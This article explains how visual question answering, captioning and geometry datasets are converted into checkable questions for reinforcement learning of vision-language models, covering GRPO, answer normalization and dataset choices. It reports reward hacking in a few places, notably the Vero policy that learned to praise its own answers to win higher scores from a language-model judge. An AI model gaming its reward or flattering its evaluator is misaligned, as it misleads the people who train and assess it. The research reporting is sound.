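# Converting Vision-Language Datasets into Verifiable Questions for Reinforcement Learning

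## What a checkable question is and how training uses it

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Since early 2025, many developers have trained these models to reason by using reinforcement learning, with a program marking each answer right or wrong. The program can only mark answers it can check, and much image data doesn't come as questions with checkable answers. People collected it to train captioning systems, test question-answering programs or examine schoolchildren. Converting a dataset means rewriting it into questions whose one correct answer is a short piece of text, a number or an option letter.

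A vision-language model usually has three parts: a visual encoder, a connection layer and a large language model (*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, 2026). The encoder turns the image into vectors, the connection layer links them to the language model, and the language model writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a reasoning task, the output is a chain of steps in words, followed by an answer. *Reinforced MLLM*, a 2025 survey by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, found that recent reinforcement learning work has mostly kept this chain in plain text, even when the question is about a picture.

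### Sampling, checking, reinforcing

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ASTERISM* (2026) traces the name to Tülu 3, a project that applied the method to mathematics and instruction following in text-only models. In each round, the model in training, or policy, receives an image and a question and produces several complete responses, or rollouts. A verifier, usually a short program, extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the reference answer stored in the dataset. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make responses like the successful ones more likely.

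*HopChain* (2026) gives the objective for the visual case:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(I,q,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\; o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I,q)}\,[R(o,a)]$$

Here *I* is the image, *q* the question, *a* the reference answer, *o* the policy's response and 𝒟 the dataset. *R* equals 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This is the objective for text-only models, except that the policy also receives the image. The reward depends only on the response and the reference answer, so the verifier compares text with text, and a response that reaches the right answer without using the image still gets the full reward.

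Before this, the common practice was to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which covers text-only training, gives two reasons for not using reward models on reasoning tasks. In large-scale training, the policy learns to score well with the reward model without doing the task well (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation. Its developers instead used two rule-based rewards of equal weight. An accuracy reward checked the final answer, which for mathematics problems had to appear in a fixed place such as a box, and a format reward checked the response's layout.

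### The group-relative advantage

A string of ones and zeros does not settle how strongly to push the policy towards or away from each response. Most of the work on images settles it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the text-only project DeepSeekMath. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate critic network to help estimate how much better or worse a response did than expected. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same question. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a rollout *i* that earned the reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

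$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. At each training step, DeepSeek-R1's developers sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts in total.

If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. In general, where *p* is the pass rate (the share of rollouts on a question that the verifier marks correct), a correct rollout gets √((1−*p*)/*p*) and a wrong one gets −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). The rarer correct rollouts are, the larger the advantage each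 one gets, whether it came from insight or a lucky guess.

The reward also doesn't distinguish between the good and bad parts of one response. *ASTERISM* points out that GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. If a policy misreads a diagram, then makes a second mistake that cancels the first and reaches the right number, the update reinforces both mistakes along with the number. Reward for a correct final answer reached by wrong reasoning or guessing is called spurious reward.

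Now suppose that all eight rollouts are correct. The mean is 1, every numerator is 0, and the standard deviation is 0 as well. Taken literally the formula gives 0/0, so implementations such as the one in *VisPlay* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator, and every advantage comes out as exactly 0. The same happens if all eight are wrong. With no advantage there is no gradient from the reward, and the policy learns nothing from the question, however much computation the eight rollouts took. (Some recipes, DeepSeek-R1's among them, add a penalty that holds the policy near a reference copy of itself. That term can still move the weights, but it carries no information about which answer was right.)

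This is common in practice. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, and found that the share of examples with non-zero advantages fell from about 40% at the start to under 20% after 256 gradient steps. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) reports a fall from about 60% to under 40% in another model. In both runs, most examples ended up contributing nothing. In *MM-EUREKA*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) filtered out groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong during training. Without the filter, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed to nearly zero.

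A program must be able to check the answer to a converted question, and the policy must get it right some of the time but not always. The second requirement is easy to forget because it depends on the model as much as on the question. A question that meets it in the first week of training may no longer meet it in the second week.

### How the practice reached images

DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. Its first-stage model, R1-Zero, trained with rule-based rewards alone and improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Other groups almost immediately tried to get the same effect with images. On 3 February, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) released *R1-V*, with code for training a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to count objects in synthetic scenes. After 100 training steps, the model's accuracy on a counting test with unfamiliar scenes rose from 48.0%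 to 82.5%. The run took half an hour on eight GPUs and cost $2.62.

Chen, Li and colleagues explain that they focused R1-V on counting and mathematics because rule-based rewards are easy to collect there. The answers were already numbers, so there was little to convert. That choice also limits what the result can support. A few weeks later, Meng and colleagues objected that R1-V had shown gains only on simple problems, and that another early project, LMM-R1, owed its reasoning gains mainly to text-only data. A third project, Kimi k1.5, had competitive results on images, but its developers released neither the model nor the training data.

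More attempts followed that spring. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) reported reproducing R1-Zero's self-reflection and growing response length in a small visual model, which they said earlier attempts had often failed to do. Wang and colleagues, however, found that training on visual tasks rarely produced longer reasoning. *Visual-RFT* (2025) applied the method to object detection, with a reward based on how well a predicted box overlaps the true one. To extend the method beyond counting, geometry and object detection, developers needed checkable questions about everything else that pictures show, and most of the available material was older than the method.

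### Three kinds of raw material

**Visual question answering data** pair an image with a question and an answer in ordinary language. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known early collection, with about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images. A typical question is "How many slices of pizza are there?" Ten people answered each question, with instructions to give a brief phrase, and 89% of the answers are a single word. Answers this short are nearly suitable for a verifier, but people may answer the same question with "white", "tan" or "off-white" and all be right.

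**Captions** are further from checkable questions because they contain no question. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected five per image, such as "A horse carrying a large load of hay and two people sitting on it." A caption is a free-form response, so many different versions are acceptable. To measure how much people differ, they collected one more human caption for each test image and scored it against the existing five. The human captions scored 0.217 on BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words and has a maximum of 1. A verifier that required an exact match would reject nearly all of these good descriptions.

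**Geometry and exam problems** have definite solutions. *GeoQA* (2021) contains 4,998 problems from Chinese middle-school exams. The task is to find an angle in 2,737 of them and a length in 1,869. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) assembled a training set, Vero-600K, from 59 datasets. One of its geometry problems shows three parallel lines cut by a fourth and gives the ratio of two angles as 3:7. The task is to find the measure of an angle, and the reference answer is 126. Such collections differ in how often the picture is needed. According to *Inter-GPS* (2021), 80.5% of the problems in GEOS, an older geometry dataset, can be solved without the diagram, compared with less than 1% in its own dataset, Geometry3K. A question that a model can answer without seeing the image is called blind-solvable.

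### One image in three formats

Converters mostly aim for one of three answer formats: a short phrase, a number, or the letter of an option. Vero-600K has examples of each. "What kind of bird is this?" has the answer "Seagull", and the answer to the parallel-line problem is a number. Both are open-answer questions, which offer no options and have one short, checkable reference answer. A multiple-choice question asks whether an obstacle blocks a robot's way to a drawer, and its reference answer is B, one of four options. In a multiple-choice question, the text before the options is called the stem, and the wrong options are called distractors.

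Sarch and colleagues check each format by a different rule. For short answers the verifier tests whether two strings are equal after some tidying of both. For numbers it parses the mathematical expression and can allow a tolerance. For options it extracts a single letter and compares it with the stored one. All three rules return 1 or 0, which makes them look interchangeable. They reward different things, and the photograph of the horse and the hay is enough to show it. From its caption a converter could write these three questions:

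| Format | Question | Reference answer | Earns 1 | Earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | What is the horse carrying besides people? | hay | "hay" | "straw"; "a big heap of hay" |
| Number | How many people are sitting on the load? | 2 | "2" | "3" |
| Option letter | What is the horse carrying besides people? A. firewood B. hay C. bricks D. barrels | B | "B" | "A", "C" or "D" |

Suppose the policy mistakes the load of hay for straw. In the short-answer format, it gets no reward. In the multiple-choice format, it picks B because hay is the option closest to straw, and it gets full reward. The short-answer rule can also reject a correct answer. "A big heap of hay" gets 0 unless the converter has stored more variants or the verifier is more lenient than strict equality. With that 0, GRPO would push the policy away from a correct reading of the picture.

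The numeric version avoids most trouble with wording, but it asks about something else, so a policy can earn its reward without recognizing the hay or even the horse. A policy can also get small numbers right by guessing common answers. Agrawal and colleagues list "2" among the ten most popular answers in their dataset.

Adding options also changes which questions produce a gradient. If the policy cannot tell what the horse is carrying, all eight of its short answers will probably be wrong, so every advantage will be 0 and the question will contribute nothing to training. If it guesses at random among four options, two of the eight rollouts will be correct on average, and when exactly two are correct, each gets the advantage of +1.73 calculated above.

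Concerns about multiple-choice options predate their use in reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues published their questions in two versions, one open-ended and one with 18 candidate answers. A year later, a review of the field, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), warned that a list of candidates can reduce the task to working out which of them is correct. It judged that one successful system had probably learned to exploit biases in the answers more than to reason about images. Those concerns were about test scores, but in reinforcement learning the score is also the training signal, so the policy learns to rely more on any shortcut that the format rewards.

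Developers have used options heavily all the same, presumably because a letter is so easy to check. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, the paper that introduced a conversion method called ReVeL, give the share of multiple-choice items in the data behind three openly available visual reasoning models:

| Training data | Multiple-choice share |
|---|---|
| Mixed-R1 | 43% |
| R1-OneVision | 80% |
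| VL-Rethinker | 45% |

They describe several older sources, including Geometry3K, as entirely multiple-choice, but Meng and colleagues list Geometry3K as fill-in-the-blank. This suggests that the same problems circulate in both formats and that a dataset's name doesn't reliably indicate which format a model trained on. Meng and colleagues kept only fill-in-the-blank problems, 15,616 in total, when training on their own collection of school mathematics, so that the verifier would mark fewer wrong solutions correct. They chose multiple choice for their 2,000 evaluation questions because it is quick and reliable to mark.

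## Turning visual question answering data into short checkable answers

Converters usually process a dataset once, before training starts. They rewrite each reference answer into a form that a simple program can match, and they discard items that don't fit any such form. Sarch and colleagues did this for Vero-600K, which they released in April 2026. They published their rules as well as the data, so readers can follow the conversion step by step.

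### Choosing the datasets

The selection began with more than 250 candidate datasets, some from large training collections such as FineVision and some from newer projects built around a single task. A first pass of mechanical tests removed datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, datasets whose images averaged under 200,000 pixels (roughly 450 by 450), and datasets of binary questions. Five low-resolution datasets stayed in because their questions were good. About 100 datasets passed.

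Sarch and colleagues excluded binary questions because they are easy to guess. A policy that guesses at random on a yes/no question has a pass rate of about 50%. With eight rollouts, the chance that all eight are right or all eight are wrong is under 1%, so the question almost always produces a gradient, and a filter based on pass rates would class it as ideally difficult. But the gradient only reinforces the rollouts that happened to guess right. The exclusion did not catch every such question. The one about the robot and the drawer, which is in the finished dataset, is a yes/no question with two extra options, "cannot be determined" and "partially reachable".

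Next came a manual inspection. For each remaining dataset, they read about 50 examples and applied three criteria:

- **Correctness:** fewer than 5% of the examples have annotation errors.
- **Unambiguity:** each question has a single verifiable answer.
- **Verifiability:** the answer format works with one of the project's reward functions.

Fifty-nine datasets passed. A sample of 50 examples gives only a rough estimate of a dataset's error rate. A dataset with errors in 10% of its items would still show two errors or fewer in the sample, and so pass, about one time in nine. The verifiability criterion depends as much on the verifier as on the dataset, because accurate answers to clear questions fail it if no reward function can parse them.

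The selection seems to have been worth the effort. On science and mathematics benchmarks, training on the selected datasets raised the average score by 4.6 points. Training on the science part of FineVision raised it by 2.9, and training on a random sample from all the candidates lowered it by 0.2. On charts and text in images, the gains were closer together, at 3.4 points for the selected datasets, 1.9 for FineVision and 2.5 for the random sample.

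### Rewriting the reference answers

A good dataset can still contain many items that a verifier can't use. Sarch and colleagues first used a vision-language model to remove ambiguous and unanswerable questions, then normalized the answers in two steps. A text-only language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, classifies each reference answer as multiple choice, numeric, string or unresolvable. Fixed rules then rewrite the answer according to its type.

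| Type | Reference answer in the source dataset | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "Option (C)" | C |
| Multiple choice | "a) 67.37" | A |
| Multiple choice | "3." | C |
| Numeric | "60°" | 60 |
| Numeric | "8 V" | 8 |
| Numeric | "8/3" | 2.6667 |
| String | "Coronal" | coronal |
| Unresolvable | "(1) 3, (2) 120" | discarded |
| Unresolvable | "(5.2,0)" | discarded |

Most of the answers that the rules changed were option labels reduced to a single capital letter. For numbers, the rules remove units, currency symbols, thousand separators and typesetting code. For strings, they only change capitals to lower case and tidy the spacing, so "coronal" and "coronal plane" remain different answers.

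These small changes affect the verifier. Once 8/3 has become 2.6667, the numeric check needs some tolerance, because a policy that works out the exact value will not produce that decimal. Once "8 V" has become 8, the reference answer no longer distinguishes volts from millivolts, so the question has to make the unit clear. The language model also sorts the answers without seeing the image, so it can classify "60°" as a number but can't check whether the angle in the diagram is 60 degrees.

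Sarch and colleagues did not apply these rules to the datasets for spatial tasks and for locating objects, because the answers were already standardized. They also exempted captioning and instruction-following data, which have no single answer to normalize.

A few datasets needed their own rules. When a reference answer was a templated solution, the converters extracted the final letter or short answer from it. VizWiz is a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The converters kept only its answerable questions with confident answers and excluded yes/no questions, which left 3,526 items.

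### What the rules discard

Some of the discarded items have reference answers that cannot be correct, so no verifier could use them. One answer gives a correlation of 1.215, another gives a mass in centimetres, and a third answers a question about a person with "Italy".

Many other discarded answers are correct. "AC = 4, BD = 4" has two values. The numeric parser doesn't support the formula "b = a cos C", and it can't handle "1.70 million" because that answer mixes digits with a word. "Isosceles triangle" was discarded because a policy could express the same thing in several ways and exact matching would accept only one. In a sample that Sarch and colleagues checked by hand, the three most common reasons for discarding an answer were multiple values, descriptive labels and unsupported notation, with about 300 cases each. All three reflect the limits of the checking program. With more effort,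 a converter could have kept some of these items, for example by splitting the question about AC and BD into two.

Other items fail because of the question. "What is this? What color?" combines two questions, so its answers can't be separated into a single target. "Please describe this photo" has no single right answer. When the dataset has several annotators per question, the rules also exclude positional descriptions such as "right" or "in the back", because they describe where something is without identifying it.

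### When ten people answer the same question

In many visual question answering datasets, including the one by Agrawal and colleagues, several people answered each question. Their disagreements can be useful or cause problems. When three annotators answered "fish", "float" and "tow", Sarch and colleagues discarded the question because the answers had no common meaning. They also discarded questions with only one correct answer if the annotators contradicted each other and no answer dominated.

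When the answers agree in meaning, their different wordings, such as "white", "tan" and "off-white", become a list of accepted strings, and a response that matches any of them earns a reward of 1. Seven of the twelve datasets in Vero-600K's knowledge and recognition category use such lists for their text answers. These seven supply about 43,000 of the category's 100,000 samples.

Test scores traditionally take account of how many people gave an answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the formula for VQA v2, the second version of the dataset by Agrawal and colleagues:

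$$\text{score}(a) = \min\left(\frac{n(a)}{3},\; 1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer and *n*(*a*) is the number of the ten annotators who gave the same answer. An answer scores 1 if three or more annotators gave it, 2/3 if two did, and 1/3 if only one did.

The two rules give different results when an annotator disagrees with the majority. TextVQA, a dataset about writing in photographs, contains the question "what type of plane is this?" Seven of its ten answers are "lape", and the others are "cargo", "ec-agg" and "airplane". A verifier that accepts any match would give "airplane" the full reward, although a policy could produce that answer from the question alone. For a question about the brand of a phone, nine answers are "nokia" and one is "toshiba", so the same verifier would reward a probable mistake as much as the consensus. Discarding questions without a consensus doesn't help,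 because both of these questions have one. A converter would have to remove the outlying answers from each list.

Using the older formula as a reward would only partly solve the problem. If four of eight rollouts answer "lape" and four answer "airplane", an any-match list gives all eight a reward of 1, and the question produces no gradient. The formula gives rewards of 1 and 1/3, which become advantages of +1 and −1, so training favors "lape". But if two rollouts answer "airplane" and the other six give answers that match nobody's, each "airplane" gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if both were fully correct. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so partial credit counts for less only when the same group contains a higher-scoring answer.

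*ReAG* (2025), which trains a model on questions that need encyclopedic knowledge, also computes the reward for each alternative reference answer and keeps the highest. When a question requires several answers, the program divides the number of items that the response and the reference share by the number of distinct items across both, and gives the reward if the result is at least 0.5. If the reference has three items and the response names two of them and nothing else, the result is 2/3 and the response passes. If the response also names two wrong items, the result falls to 2/5 and the response fails. This rule keeps a kind of question that Vero-600K's rules discard, but it gives full reward to some incomplete answers.

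### Changing the question

Sometimes the reference answer is good but too long to match. ReachQA, a dataset of reasoning questions about charts, has many such answers. Sarch and colleagues rewrote each item with a long answer as a single verifiable query to keep it in the data. Suppose a question asks how sales developed in four regions, and the stored answer is a paragraph that names Asia as the fastest-growing. A converter could replace the question with "In which region did sales grow fastest?" and store "asia". The policy still has to compare four lines on the chart, but it is no longer rewarded for describing them. Vero-600K contains 7,708 ReachQA items, all with a number or a short text as the answer.

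A milder change keeps the question and adds an instruction stating the required type of answer. A common one is "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Without it, a policy might respond to "Are the cows standing or sitting?" with a full sentence, and strict matching against "standing" would mark this correct response wrong.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts*, used such instructions to convert data not prepared for reinforcement learning. Their model chooses between reasoning in plain words and reasoning with object coordinates, and they wanted to train it on a wide range of tasks. They took questions and answers from the supervised training data of two earlier model families, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL, and used a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to determine the type of each answer. They then collected responses from several models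 and added an instruction about the answer type to some of the questions. The responses presumably helped them spot questions that models tended to answer in an unusable form.

Li and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers they could check with rules. They also removed any question that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered correctly in all eight attempts. About 22,000 questions remained.

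For part of Vero-600K, Sarch and colleagues instead deleted instructions about the answer from the end of the prompts. They used one general system prompt, which the model receives before every question. It asks for exactly one boxed result if the question has a definite, concise answer, and no box otherwise. The model has to work out which kind of question it has received. An explicit instruction makes matching more reliable, but it also makes guessing easier. For example, "answer with a whole number" rules out most of the wrong answers to a counting question.

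### What normalization did for training

Sarch and colleagues tested their answer rules by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on data with and without them. They ran the comparison in the three categories where the rules apply, and scored each model on benchmarks from the same category:

| Category | Unfiltered data | With answer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Charts and text in images | 60.0 | 59.9 |
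| Science and mathematics | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 62.5 | 64.6 |

The gain of 2.1 points in knowledge and recognition is substantial, but the other two differences are too small to be meaningful. The comparison doesn't show what caused the gain, because the rules rewrote some answers and discarded others. Discarding questions on which people disagreed seems likely to have helped more than changing "Coronal" to "coronal", since knowledge and recognition contains most of the multi-annotator datasets. The science data also support this explanation, because most of the rewriting concerned option labels, which are common there, and it made no measurable difference. Only a separate run for each change could settle the question.

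Another experiment suggests that converting ordinary visual question answering data helps, though hardly at all on the skills the converted questions were meant to train. In a run with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, Sarch and colleagues left out the knowledge and recognition category and divided its share among the other four categories in the experiment. The average gain over the starting model fell from 5.8 points to 4.9. The knowledge and recognition score rose by about the same amount either way, 1.9 points without the category and 1.8 with it. The gains shrank in other areas, most of all in charts and text in images, where the gain fell from 8.6 points to 6.4.

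They also don't train a model to reason at length. After training on this category alone, the same model used about 76 words of reasoning per question, compared with 1,576 after training on science and mathematics.

### What is lost with the long answers

Other projects accept a narrower range of answers. To teach general visual reasoning, Zha, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the training set for *Vision-G1* from 46 datasets in five domains. They kept items whose answer was a number, an option, yes or no, or another single word, and removed those with free-form answers. Taken literally, this rule excludes two-word answers such as "golden retriever". It also keeps the yes/no questions that Sarch and colleagues excluded, so the two groups disagree about which short answers are safe to reward.

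The resulting model averaged 63.0 on six reasoning benchmarks, up from 59.3 for the starting model. But Zha and colleagues scored it with the same answer-matching rules they had used in training, so these scores would not show if it had become worse at explaining or describing what it saw.

Selecting questions for easily checked answers can leave very few of some types. *PaLMR* (2026) adds a score during training for how well the reasoning fits the image, because rewarding only exact answers tends to favor textual accuracy over accurate perception. It still used direct matching to check final answers, so it removed tasks that call for free-form answers or long transcriptions of text. Of the 4,728 remaining samples, 1,441 were mathematics questions and only 17 were about reading text in images.

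Six of those 17 came from InfographicVQA, a dataset that supplies 12,223 samples to Vero-600K. The two projects started from different pools, and PaLMR's developers also removed questions that were too hard for their base model, so answer length can't explain the whole difference. Still, InfographicVQA contains thousands of questions with short answers. Excluding a whole type of task because its answers seem too wordy may discard many usable questions.

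Vero provides direct evidence of harm. Sarch and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 samples from the five categories with checkable answers, leaving out captioning and instruction following. Its score on benchmarks for those two skills fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it had started to give terse answers to everything. Adding the general instruction about boxed results raised the score to 47.7, so more than half of the loss was a habit that a better prompt could undo. Recovering the rest required adding 100,000 captioning and instruction-following samples, many of them judged by a language model, which raised the score to 70.6.

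A judge of this kind lets a dataset keep questions that string matching would exclude. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses rules to check option letters, numbers and formulas, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check answers without a fixed form. That setup would allow both "isosceles triangle" and the paragraph about sales in four regions. However, the judge can be wrong. In early runs of Vero, the policy learned to praise its own answers to get higher scores from the judge, and Sarch and colleagues had to instruct the judge to give the lowest score to any response that did so.

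## Turning geometry and mathematics problems into numeric targets

Most geometry problems have a single correct value, such as an angle, so a program can check an answer by comparing two numbers. This takes little computation and requires no judge or list of accepted wordings. The older geometry datasets also came from exams and textbooks, so the correct answers were already available. Geometry and counting were therefore obvious places to start when developers began applying reinforcement learning to images. Visual mathematics still dominates this kind of training, according to *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

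### From exam options to stored numbers

Few of these datasets originally required a numeric answer. *GeoQA* and *Inter-GPS* (which introduced Geometry3K) both define a problem as a text, a diagram and four numerical options, one of which is correct. The converter therefore only has to delete the options and replace the stored letter with the value it stands for.

Another way to get a numeric answer is to run a program, as in GeoQA. Trained students wrote a short program for each problem, using operations such as the Pythagorean theorem and constants such as 90 and π. The programs have at most four steps, which excluded some hard problems. *An Augmented Benchmark Dataset for Geometric Question Answering* (Cao and Xiao, 2022) allowed up to eight steps and added 2,518 problems, 636 of them about areas. The resulting dataset, GeoQA+, has 7,528 problems.

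Geo170K consists of rewritten versions of older problems. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2023), in *G-LLaVA*, had a text-only version of ChatGPT paraphrase the problems, change their numbers and reverse them, which produced more than 110,000 question-answer pairs. One original problem describes a railway barrier with a short arm 1 unit long and a long arm 16 units long, so lowering the tip of the short arm by 0.5 raises the tip of the long arm by 8. The reversed question gives the rise and asks for the length of the short arm, which is already known from the original problem to be 1. Gao and colleagues kept only the reversed questions that ChatGPT answered correctly.

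*GeomVerse* (Kazemi, Alvari and colleagues, 2023) had numeric answers from the start. A program generated its problems by combining 12 shapes and 68 formulas. To make a problem harder, the program leaves out a value that a formula needs and attaches another shape from which the solver can calculate it. The program works out the answer as it builds the problem, so no annotator has to supply one.

*NoisyRollout* (2025) and *SoTA with Less* (2025) both describe removing the answer options from Geometry3K to prevent guessing. *Shuffle-R1* (2025) also used the dataset without options.

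| Dataset | Original form | Form in later training sets |
|---|---|---|
| GeoQA+ | Four options | Option letter in Vero-600K |
| Geometry3K | Four options | Open answer in *NoisyRollout*, *Shuffle-R1* and *SoTA with Less* |
| Geo170K | Worked solution, with or without options | Option letter in Vero-600K |
| MMK12 | Fill-in-the-blank | Open answer in *NoisyRollout* and *Shuffle-R1*; letter or number in Vero-600K |
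| GeomVerse | Number | Number in Vero-600K |

Vero-600K, released in 2026, still uses option letters as the answers to 16,047 problems from Geo170K and 5,665 from GeoQA+, which together make up more than a fifth of its science and mathematics category. Sarch and colleagues translated GeoQA+ into English and reduced each answer to one letter, but they don't explain why in their dataset appendix. Convenience seems the most likely reason, since a letter has no unit and needs no rounding. But the choice is odd for a project that excluded yes/no questions because they are easy to guess. The rule that turns "a) 67.37" into A also discards a usable numeric target.

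Numerical options also help a solver notice when a calculation has gone wrong. The 2021 solver in *GeoQA* wrote several candidate programs and used the first one that ran and gave a value among the options. It solved 46.3% of the problems with one candidate and 60.0% with ten. A policy can do much the same within one response by recalculating whenever its result isn't among the options.

Removing the answer options prevents weak models from gaining points by guessing among them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, scored models on 754 problems from Geo170K by comparing only the numbers in their answers. Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model, solved 13.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

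### One problem from start to finish

One Geometry3K problem printed in *Inter-GPS* concerns a circle with center K. According to the text, chord MN is 16 units long and arc MN measures 98°. Only the diagram shows that the radius is 10 and that radius KL crosses the chord at a right angle at point P. The task is to find LN to the nearest hundredth. The options are 6.93, 7.50, 8.94 and 10.00, and the stored answer is C.

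A radius perpendicular to a chord cuts it in half, so PN is 8. The Pythagorean theorem then gives

$$KP = \sqrt{10^2 - 8^2} = 6, \qquad PL = 10 - 6 = 4, \qquad LN = \sqrt{4^2 + 8^2} = 4\sqrt{5} \approx 8.94.$$

The simplest conversion deletes the options and stores 8.94 as the target, but it leaves an error in the problem. The 98° in the text is wrong, because a chord of length 16 in a circle of radius 10 cuts off an arc of about 106°. A policy that combines the 98° with the radius gets 8.29, and one that combines it with the chord gets 8.79. Both values are closer to 8.94 than to any other option, so in the original format both policies would probably choose C and earn the reward despite the error. With a strict numeric target, both get 0 even though they used information from the question.

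The solution doesn't need the arc, so the converter can delete it. The converter must also change "measure" to "length", because a policy might take the "measure" of LN to mean the arc from L to N, in degrees. None of the original answer options is a plausible size for that arc, but the converted question doesn't include them.

| Stage | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | MN = 16 and arc MN = 98°. Find the measure of LN to the nearest hundredth. A. 6.93 B. 7.50 C. 8.94 D. 10.00 | C |
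| Options removed | MN = 16 and arc MN = 98°. Find the measure of LN to the nearest hundredth. | 8.94 |
| Corrected, decimal answer | MN = 16. Find the length of segment LN to the nearest hundredth. | 8.94 |
| Corrected, exact answer | MN = 16. Find the exact length of segment LN. | 4√5 |

This problem gives no unit, so the reference answer needs none. Another Geometry3K problem asks for the perimeter of a parallelogram and gives the unit, centimetres, only in the diagram. If the converter stores 22.4 and doesn't change the question, a policy that correctly answers "224 mm" gets no reward. Adding "in centimetres" to the question prevents this mismatch.

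A rule that replaces letters with values would not have found the wrong arc. Somebody, or some model, has to solve the problem.

### Roots, rounding and scale

The converter also has to choose between an exact expression and a decimal. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) trained on a public copy of Geometry3K, prepared for reinforcement learning, that keeps exact expressions. One item reads only "Find x." and has the reference answer 2√221. Storing the root avoids rounding, but the verifier then has to treat √884 as the same number and needs a rule for decimal answers such as 29.73. Extracting only the digits, as Wu and colleagues seem to have done, would reduce 2√221 to 2 and 221.

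A decimal is easier to compare, provided that the question states the precision. Kazemi and colleagues included instructions in each question to take π as 3.14 and round calculations to two decimal places. Small rounding errors can still add up over a long solution, so they removed every problem whose answer changed by more than 3% when the solver rounded intermediate steps. They also allowed a 3% tolerance in marking, so that a model that kept full precision would still be marked correct. Fractions such as 8/3 raise the same issue.

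The converter can drop the degree sign from an angle as long as the question asks for degrees. Otherwise, π/3 radians would also be a correct answer when the target is 60.

Gao and colleagues point out that a diagram still fits its problem if every length in the problem is multiplied by the same number. They doubled the lengths in the barrier problem, which changed the answer from 8 to 16 without changing the picture. The policy has to take the lengths from the text because the drawing doesn't show which answer is right. If the diagram has lengths printed on it, scaling only the text means the two no longer match. Angles don't change with scale, so a policy might estimate one from an accurate drawing without ever using a theorem.

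### Answers that are not a single number

**Free variables.** One Geo170K version of the barrier problem labels the arms *a* and *b* and the drop *d*, gives their values in brackets, and requires the rise as a function of all three. The worked solution derives *bd*/*a* and then substitutes the values to get 8. A policy that stops at *bd*/*a* answers the question as written but gets no reward from a verifier that checks for 8. The converter can change the question to require the number, or store the formula and use a verifier that compares algebraic expressions.

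Another version of this problem asks how much the *length* of the long arm increases. The arm's end rises but its length stays the same, yet the stored answer is still 8. A filter that checks only whether the answer is right would let this question through.

**Multi-part questions.** When the second part of a question builds on the first, anyone splitting an answer such as "(1) 3, (2) 120" into two items has to decide whether to state the first result in the second item. Stating it gives away the answer to the first item, but omitting it makes the second item harder.

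**Proofs.** An ordinary written proof has no numeric target, and converting only calculation problems leaves out a large part of school geometry. *Geo-LLaVA* (2024) reports that GeoMath, a collection of solid geometry problems, has 3,474 proof problems, 4,258 multiple-choice problems and 1,423 fill-in-the-blank problems.

*GeoChallenge* (2026), an evaluation benchmark, offers a partial solution. Each question lists several possible conclusions and asks which follow from the given facts, and more than one may be correct. Random guessing finds exactly the right set 6.25% of the time, compared with 25% for a single-answer question with four options. This format could also be used for training, but it would reward the right conclusions whether or not the policy could prove them.

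### How MMK12 was built

Meng and colleagues built MMK12 because existing datasets were too narrow or had unreliable answers. Geometry3K covers only geometry, and some larger collections use synthetic diagrams with little variety. MultiMath has varied images from real sources, but GPT-4o wrote its reference answers.

They collected illustrated problems from Chinese textbooks and exam papers, with their final answers and worked solutions. They used a language model to help translate everything into English and refine the wording. They then kept only the fill-in-the-blank problems and parsed the answers with Math-Verify, a program that reads mathematical expressions. Of the 15,616 training problems, 455 are from elementary school, 9,776 from middle school and 5,385 from high school.

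An answer that the verifier can parse may still be wrong, so MMK12 relies on its published sources and human checking for correctness. Translation is a likely source of new errors, because a mistranslated condition can change the problem without changing the stored answer.

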